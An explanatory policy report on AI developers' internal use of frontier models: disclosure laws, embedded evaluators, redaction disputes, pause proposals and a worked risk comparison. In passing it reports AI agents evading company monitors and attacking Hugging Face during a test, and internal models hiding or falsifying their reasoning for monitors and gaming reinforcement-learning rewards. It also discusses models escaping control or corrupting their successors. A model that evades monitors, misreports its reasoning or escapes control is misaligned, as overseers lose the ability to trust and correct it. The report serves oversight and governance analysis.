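| What developers report | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | How a model has been and will be used, including to build, oversee or test other models |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
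| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In the report on each model |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What stays secret | The summaries and incident reports | The summaries | Most of the report, which goes to the regulator |

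Californians cannot obtain the summaries through the state's public records law. They can read each large developer's safety framework, which must cover how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers must also publish reports on the models they release. In the EU, similar disclosures go directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In New York, an incident report must state whether internal use was involved, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's law also protects employees who report dangers. This protection may be a better check on a secretive chief executive than summaries written by the executive's own company.

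The state laws have two important gaps. A developer summarises its own assessments, and SB 53 does not require anyone else to check them. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. An executive's quiet use of an obedient model to gain influence would probably fall outside that definition, so the developer might never mention it in its summaries.

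The EU code requires developers to file a report when they put a model on the European market, so they might never have to file one for a model they keep for themselves.

Older laws might cover more than their drafters intended. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Regulators might therefore be able to act without new legislation, but this broad reading is only one possible interpretation, and a company with a valuable model would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court.

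The legal publication Lawfare wrote in October that the US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. For the models it covers, this could provide better evidence than California's summaries, because officials can test the model instead of reading about it. But the 30 days are counted back from the release date, and a model that stays internal doesn't have one. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public cannot judge how well it works.

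### What developers could disclose

A law can require a report on internal use without specifying its contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for such reports. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does work that shapes the company's research or core systems, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that also writes training data for its successor.

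The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. On capabilities, the developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how far ahead the internal models are in areas such as hacking, and what share of its computing power for running models goes to them. On usage, it would say what tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. On safety, it would explain how it monitors its models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitors. On governance, it would state which uses are banned, how it plans to respond to bad behaviour, and how many employees have access and how senior they are.

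The proportion of changes that are reviewed may be the most revealing figure, because it bears directly on whether a model could corrupt its successor. Charnock and colleagues include it among four disclosures that companies should make first. The other three are the capability gap, the safety measures, and what behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond. The four do not include who has access to the model, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether a few people control a powerful model.

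Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a common standard so that one report could satisfy California, New York and the EU. Whenever a developer began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write a report arguing that this use was safe. The report could generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous model. Details about threats from insiders would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

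Both groups therefore want reports when something important changes. Charnock and colleagues also want a report after 90 days if nothing important has changed. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but the six weeks Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it could fall between two quarterly reports. A report prompted by a change would arrive sooner if the developer admitted the change was significant. Charnock and colleagues also prefer a separate report to a section in a model's system card, because a company that stops releasing models would also stop publishing system cards.

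They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written report could later be used against them. That risk deters lying only where contrary evidence is likely to emerge, and a company has most of the evidence about its internal models. Disclosure rules could also discourage a company from looking closely at its own practices, because it would have to report whatever it found.

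### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to use them, and talk to staff, which lets them check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

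Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which tests of the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but recent experience supports it. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood found several ways agents could avoid the company's monitoring as it stood in July. They also found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when they started.

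In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 18 September it named Accenture, a consulting firm, as a partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic by 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

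Outside checks have an obvious weakness when the developer pays for them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the evaluator, Accenture, which is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, although it accepted free use of the models. During discussions with METR, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

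Evaluators' dependence on the company's goodwill may be harder to fix. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which a compute cap would regulate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. An evaluator with a legal right of access would worry less about this.

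Outsiders with access also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready for it. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Until that changes, an evaluator's verdict is partly a personal judgement, and Cotra wants the evidence behind it published so that other researchers can dispute it. Embedded evaluators could still verify simpler facts, such as which models a company is running and who has access to them.

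### Rivals and thieves

The main objection to openness is that it helps the wrong people. Rivals could use a company's estimates of how fast its methods are improving to work out which research is worth copying. An attacker or a misaligned model could use a precise description of a monitor to avoid it. Competitors might move most of their own chips to internal research if they learned that one company had done so.

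Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill on it. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk, because confidential data can stay on the company's network.

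Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators, sometimes delaying publication until the details are less useful to rivals. This works well for much of what outsiders need to know. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that 3,000 employees use a model, that they started on 1 May, or that experts review 40% of the changes it makes to the training process.

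Outside review works less well when the evidence about risk is also a trade secret. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of research speed, and Anthropic redacted material that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the embedded team's publications but can still require some redactions.

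Some of those redactions may well be justified, since publishing a faster way to train models could speed up every developer. But the company decides what to remove, and embarrassing information can also be commercially sensitive. A second evaluator with the same access, or a regulator who can read the full text, could check whether the redactions were necessary and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

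### Government power to block internal use

Even if a developer sent California a summary describing an alarming internal model, SB 53 would not give the state's Office of Emergency Services the power to stop the developer from using the model. Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. It would also let the government block a company from training a model, or from using it internally, if the model's capabilities had reached dangerous levels without matching improvements in safety.

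Restricting a company's internal use of a model would close the largest gap in rules based on release, but it would be much harder to enforce. Anyone can see whether a company is still selling a model, but to know whether its staff have stopped using one, the government would need evaluators on site and reliable records of what the company's chips are doing.

The power to block could concentrate power. Officials could stop a company from using its best model and then use it themselves, or spare a company whose leaders supported them. This would be harder if the criteria were published, companies could appeal to the courts, and the same rules applied to government agencies that use the model.

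Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want complying with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks liability is not enough on its own. This is especially true of internal use, because a victim can sue only after the harm and may never learn that a hidden model caused it.

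### Checking a claim that a model is "internal only"

The phrase "internal only" means customers do not have the model, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the model's use might be. The table applies five questions to Anthropic's Model 2 and lists the evidence needed to answer each one properly.

| Question | What is known about Model 2 | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | Anthropic's staff, heavily | Numbers of employees, contractors and agents with access, and how senior the people are |
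| For what? | Coding, agentic work and generating data | A log of tasks, marking any that affect its successor or the company's safety tests |
| With what permissions? | Agentic work requires at least some tools | A list of what it can change, run or send without approval |
| Since when? | Mid-July 2026 at the latest | The date of first use for each checkpoint, including use by small teams |
| Who has verified this? | METR reviewed parts of the risk report that covers it, but its later research-speed team did not use unreleased models | Confirmation from an evaluator who can inspect the logs and try the model |

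The date comes from thezvi, who notes that Anthropic's August risk report covers the situation on 15 July. The third question matters most for judging autonomy. If Model 2 can merge its own changes and start training jobs, withholding it from customers does not limit what it could do to Anthropic's next model.

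## Held in reserve or never built

If a developer never builds a model, nobody has to audit it, and there is no risk that it will alter its successor's training data, that thieves will copy it, or that a new chief executive will decide to sell it. But nobody can use it to find a flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker does, and researchers can't study it to learn how a model of that strength behaves.

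A developer may be ready to train a stronger model but unwilling to release it publicly yet. It can train the model and use it inside the company, train it and store it except when running safety tests, or leave it untrained.

### What each choice gains and risks

| | Train and use internally | Train and store, except for safety tests | Do not train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on the real system | Yes, including how it behaves in real work | Yes, but only in tests | No, only on older models |
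| Defence, such as repairing software | Yes | Only if the developer takes it out of storage | Only what older models can do |
| Insurance against a rival's model | Ready at once | Ready within days or weeks | Takes months of training |
| Theft | Highest risk | Lower risk | No weights to steal, though thieves can still take the methods |
| Escape or sabotage | Highest risk | Mainly during tests | None from this model |
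| Faster AI research | Yes | Little, beyond what the training run taught | Only from older models |
| Later decision to release | Can take effect quickly | Can take effect quickly | Takes months of training first |

Researchers learn the most from internal use, since real work at Anthropic and OpenAI has exposed misbehaviour that tests missed. Internal use can also benefit people without access to the model. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can build on the result.

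Keeping a model in storage gives up most of that benefit. It doesn't remove the risk of escape either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

Declining to train one model is a much smaller step than stopping AI research. The company still has its older models, chips and staff, and can use them to keep improving its methods for the next attempt. The gains in the last column are therefore largest when the company, or a government, also restrains the research.

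### A worked case

Suppose a developer could finish a model today and wants to keep it from the public for three years. All the numbers in this example are made up to show how the risks combine.

Suppose a model that staff use has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen and a 2% chance of escaping, either by copying its weights or by starting a deployment that staff cannot shut down. Suppose also that a stored model's yearly chances are 1% for theft and 0.5% for escape, and that all these chances are independent.

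A 5% yearly chance of theft leaves a 95% chance of avoiding it each year. Over three years, the chance of avoiding it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the chance of theft is about 14%. Adding the chance of escape brings the total for internal use to 19%. The same calculation for storage gives 4%.

If a rival finishes an equally strong model after one year and uses it internally, with the same 5% and 2% yearly risks, the public faces the risk of a model this strong getting loose from either company. The table therefore adds the rival's two years of risk to each choice.

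The final assumption is that the chance of the developer releasing the model before its safeguards are ready rises from 5% in the first year to 10% in the second and 20% in the third. Pressure to release grows over this time because investors want revenue, customers have heard about the model, and the memory of the original warning fades.

| Chance of at least one such event within three years (all figures rest on assumed numbers) | Train and use | Train and store | Do not train |
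|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Theft or escape | 19% | 4% | 0% |
| Theft or escape, with a rival's equal model after one year | 30% | 17% | 13% |
| Theft, escape or early release, with no rival | 45% | 35% | 0% |
| Theft, escape or early release, with a rival | 52% | 43% | 13% |

A developer with no rival removes the danger completely by not training the model. If a rival builds the same model, the developer that held back faces a 13% risk it cannot control. Training its own model would still increase that risk, by about 4 percentage points if it stored the model and 17 if it used it.

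Storage could offset those 4 points. The developer would have a year to study the model before the rival had one, and might discover something that made the rival's model safer too. On these numbers, the discovery would have to cut the rival's risk by nearly a third, from 13% to about 9%, and the rival would have to hear about it and act on it. Internal use cannot offset its risk this way, because its own 19% is higher than the rival's 13%. Total risk would rise even if the research made the rival's model perfectly safe. Internal use would need other benefits to justify it, such as repairing so much software that a loose model could do less damage.

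The result changes again if the rival publishes its weights after a year. Everybody then has an equally strong model, and nobody has much reason to steal the developer's copy. Not building the model would have avoided only the first year's risk, 7% for internal use or 1.5% for storage. A developer that expected this might reasonably accept the 1.5% risk of storage to gain a year to prepare defences.

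Pressure to release a model weakens the case for storing it more than anything else does. A stored model is more than four times safer than a used one without that pressure, but with it the risk is 35% for a stored model and 45% for a used one. Locks and disconnected networks slow down thieves but don't stop people who are allowed to open the locks. The 0% risk for an untrained model also assumes that the company keeps to its decision not to train it. The company would face pressure to reverse that decision too, but if it gave in, training would take months, and staff, evaluators or governments could object in the meantime.

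The table makes not training look better than it is because it leaves out benefits. It also leaves out how internal use speeds up AI research, so internal use looks better than it should. In an earlier example, a company doing research with its previous model instead of its newest one progressed about 15% more slowly. If that held for three years, the company would gain about half a year of progress from internal use, and the dangers of the next model would arrive that much sooner.

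### Where people stand

Amodei wants slower progress but gives three reasons against stopping or pausing. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also thinks that researchers need models worth studying. In September he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. Trying to align them, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

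This is a good argument for studying existing models, but it less clearly supports training stronger ones. If existing models offer almost endless material to study, researchers could work on them for years without training another. To justify a new model, Amodei also needs to claim that stronger models will fail in ways that today's do not, and that nobody can find those failures without building the stronger models. His comparison with bacteria suggests that this is at least possible.

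The AI Futures Project wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland, writing for the group, says this would buy time and show China that the US was serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. US companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without falling behind.

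In July the group published a plan for a verified slowdown by the US and China, rather than a permanent stop. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly and safely. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the plan's writers as wanting development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. The AI Futures Project has since said that it may be good in practice to start with domestic rules, although the plan puts the international deal first.

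Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI. If Amodei is right, the US could find much of the time it needs within its lead over China, but on Lifland's view no country's lead is long enough, and only an agreement between countries can provide the time.

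The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction, wants a longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

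The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would ban new models on the scale of ones that anybody can already download. By the team's figures, the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times as much computation to train as the limit allows. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that led towards superintelligence. The halt might last for decades, until alignment research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked.

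Scher and colleagues also give the most direct reason for never building a model rather than holding it in reserve. If a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors have to control what every large group of chips runs as well as what it trains. Stopping before such a model exists is much less intrusive. They wanted to halt before AI could automate AI research, and wrote in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then. Since then, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude has come to lead about a quarter of the company's research and development. Some of the controls that the treaty was designed to avoid may therefore already be necessary.

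### The debate among staff

Some of the employees in Mills's November report thought the companies could find a way to control their strongest models. The alternatives under discussion were to stop training new ones or to keep them inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

Two of the reasons for concern apply at least as strongly to using a model internally as to releasing it, because a model withheld from customers can still have access to the company's own code, chips and training runs. The first is that reinforcement learning can reward cheating, and more capable models get better at cheating. The second is that, according to the sources, the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the monitors.

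These accounts are hard to assess without knowing how often the behaviour occurs. If it is common, it undermines one of the more reassuring findings of METR's spring assessment, that the best models could not solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that monitors could read. A single researcher in the report made the more alarming prediction that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods will then stop working.

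For these employees, internal-only use makes sense if the main worry is what customers would do with the model, but much less sense if the worry is that nobody can control it. Storing the model unused would address that worry better, but few boards would approve an expensive training run if the company then refused to use the result. A company that agrees to train a model is probably already inclined to use it.

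Neither company has promised to stop training. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

### Do chips and ideas pile up?

One objection to leaving models unbuilt is that the ingredients for training them keep accumulating. When training resumes, the first new model could be far stronger than the last, and nobody would have had practice with models of intermediate strength. People in AI call this an overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, and many had modems.

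A developer that resumes large training runs after a three-year halt could make a large jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If the supply of chips also doubles each year, the developer would gain a factor of 8 from chips (2 × 2 × 2) and 27 from methods (3 × 3 × 3) over the three years. Its first new model could use the equivalent of 216 times as much computing power as its last.

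Most of that jump comes from research. If the halt covered research as well as training, only the factor of 8 from growth in chips would remain, and if it also stopped that growth, there would be no jump. This is why the MIRI team would restrict research, though it admits that doing so is normally a bad idea. Methods also improve unevenly. The team cites an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

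The treaty would let countries keep their chips, so a government that abandoned it could start training quickly, and the others would have little time to respond. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. The team chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

The objection is much weaker when a single company declines to train a single model, because its rivals keep going and the world still gets the intermediate steps from them. There has also been no large stock of idle chips in 2026, and Second Thoughts argues that the overhang had become a shortage by the second quarter. But chips serving customers can be switched to training, so a sudden jump is still possible during a shortage, though expensive.

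Holding models in reserve produces an overhang too. If a company trains three generations in secret and then releases the latest, or has it stolen, everyone outside the company faces three generations of progress at once. Gradual progress helps society adapt only when society can see the steps. The overhang argument therefore supports gradual release more strongly than it supports secret training.

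### Will rivals build it anyway?

Axios has described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better for itself by refusing to. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and influence, and another company builds the dangerous model anyway.

Several people at AI companies say they want a way out of the race. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the attack on Hugging Face that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Such statements are easy to make, but they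 suggest that companies mainly lack a way to check what the others are doing.

A company that holds back alone delays the frontier by months at best, because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart. If the US as a whole held back, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China halted together, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide. The followers might take longer if they slowed down too, as the AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to do.

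The prospect of a rival can also be a reason not to build a stronger model. Parrack calls the US lead over China "functionally illusory" if spies can steal the weights or the methods overnight. In that case, a US company that trains a stronger model may end up giving China one too. Parrack wants the US to slow down and use the time to improve security, and he thinks its lead is large enough to allow this. He estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. Racing also causes delays. OpenAI has lost between weeks and months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

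Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's wish to lead the industry so that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices. Mowshowitz thinks this also draws them into racing towards superintelligence, and that even the practices Anthropic wants them to copy are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example when it is not in front, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and still have some influence.

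A reserve model could help find and repair the flaws that a rival's model might attack. It would do far less against a biological weapon, because people would still have to make and distribute any vaccine it helped design. For some threats, a company could get much of the same protection by keeping the chips, data and staff ready for a training run that it hoped never to start. It would react months later than a company with a finished model, but a thief could take only its methods.

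Rivals often build what one company declines to build, so one company's restraint cannot be relied on for long. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because a few months may be enough to finish a security project, and governments can ask other companies to match the one that stops first.

### A promise that the company can change

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

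On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause. Time reported the change the same day. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the summary in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

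In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It said the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The policy still says that in two situations Anthropic will delay both developing and deploying a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. As with releases, it would then wait until it had a strong argument for safety or lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with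 such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It would then wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. That competitor's progress removes the lead, and its carelessness means that not everyone has strong protections. Since the leading companies are only a few months apart, this is also when they would be most tempted to abandon a pause.

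Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards disaster. The second version of the policy also let it do so if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but he accepted that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

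Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought a company was better off admitting its limits than leaving in place a promise it would not honour. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund still worried that Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

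METR's Chris Painter, who had read an early draft, told Time that the change showed Anthropic moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reproduces the remark. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July.

None of this shows bad faith, and a company should be able to correct a policy that no longer works. Anthropic has also held back without a binding promise, by delaying its next pretraining run in November. But the history matters a great deal for a model in reserve, because outsiders may have only days between a company abandoning its promise to withhold a finished model and the model being used or released, compared with the months it takes to train a new one.

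A company could make a promise about a stored model harder to break by giving part of the decryption key to an outside trustee, so that its executives could not open the file alone. It could also publish a rule that any change to its plans would take effect only after 90 days, or delete the weights once the safety tests were finished. Deletion would leave the company almost where it would be if it had never built the model, except that it would know the method worked and could repeat the training run.

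### A joint project with no competitor

Many of the reasons for haste disappear if only one organisation in the world can build such models. If several governments merged their efforts, monitored all large groups of chips and allowed nobody else to train at that scale, their joint project would need no insurance against a rival, and nobody could argue that a worse developer would build the model anyway.

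It would also face less pressure to release. If the chance of an early release stayed at 2% a year instead of rising from 5% to 20%, the three-year risk from a stored model in the worked case would fall from 35% to 10%. The risk would stay above the 4% from theft and escape alone because others could still press for release. Patients would want cures, governments would want a return on what they had spent, and officials might want the model for themselves.

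Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging Western companies' efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. China might speed up in response.

The effect on theft is uncertain too. One organisation has fewer systems to defend than three, and can spend more on each. But a central project might hire far more people than the companies it replaced, and any of them could make a mistake or sell a secret. Forethought also thinks a central project might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

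Suppose that three companies each held a similar model, and each had a 5% chance per year of having it stolen. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 37%. A single joint project with the same yearly risk would have a 14% chance, or 27% if its importance attracted better thieves and doubled the yearly risk to 10%. On these assumptions, the joint project is safer until thieves are nearly three times as likely to succeed against it in a given year as against any one company. However, a theft from the joint project would do more harm than a theft from one of several companies with similar models, because it would give the project its first competitor and might restart the race that the project was meant to end.

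With no rival, the main reasons left to build the model are its benefits and the chance to study it. Safety researchers may learn fastest in the first months after a powerful system exists, when they can experiment on it directly and the easy discoveries haven't run out. A joint project might therefore build the model and then hold it back for a period of intensive research.

*Optimal timing for superintelligence* weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths of people waiting for better medicine. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause between building a superintelligence and launching it was months to a few years. The calculation assumes that the danger begins at launch, so it fits a project that can keep its model secure better than one whose model is likely to be stolen. The paper also compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, and one critic replied that its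 analysis lets a planner decide whether to operate without asking what the patient wants.

That objection is especially serious for a joint project, because people who disagreed with its decisions would have nowhere else to go. Competing companies check one another to some extent. A worried employee can move to a rival, customers can leave, and an evaluator can ask why one developer lacks a safeguard that another has. With only one project, a mistake in its methods would affect every advanced model, and no rival could restrain a small group that gained control of it.

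*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that if a single project dominated, the institution governing it would be extremely important, and that having several projects would reduce much of the concern. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western efforts would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, but considers the question very unclear. Scher and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, but they include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. They fear that without a halt, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. A monitored project should be better than that, but only if its monitors are truly independent of the people running it.

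Such a project would have to create the checks that rivals now provide. The participating governments could each keep inspectors on site and hold part of the key to the weights, so that no country could use or release the model alone. Two teams could test the model without seeing each other's results. Staff would need a protected way to report problems to several legislatures, since they could not take their concerns to a competitor. Because it would have no competitors to race, the project could set up all of this before it trained anything.
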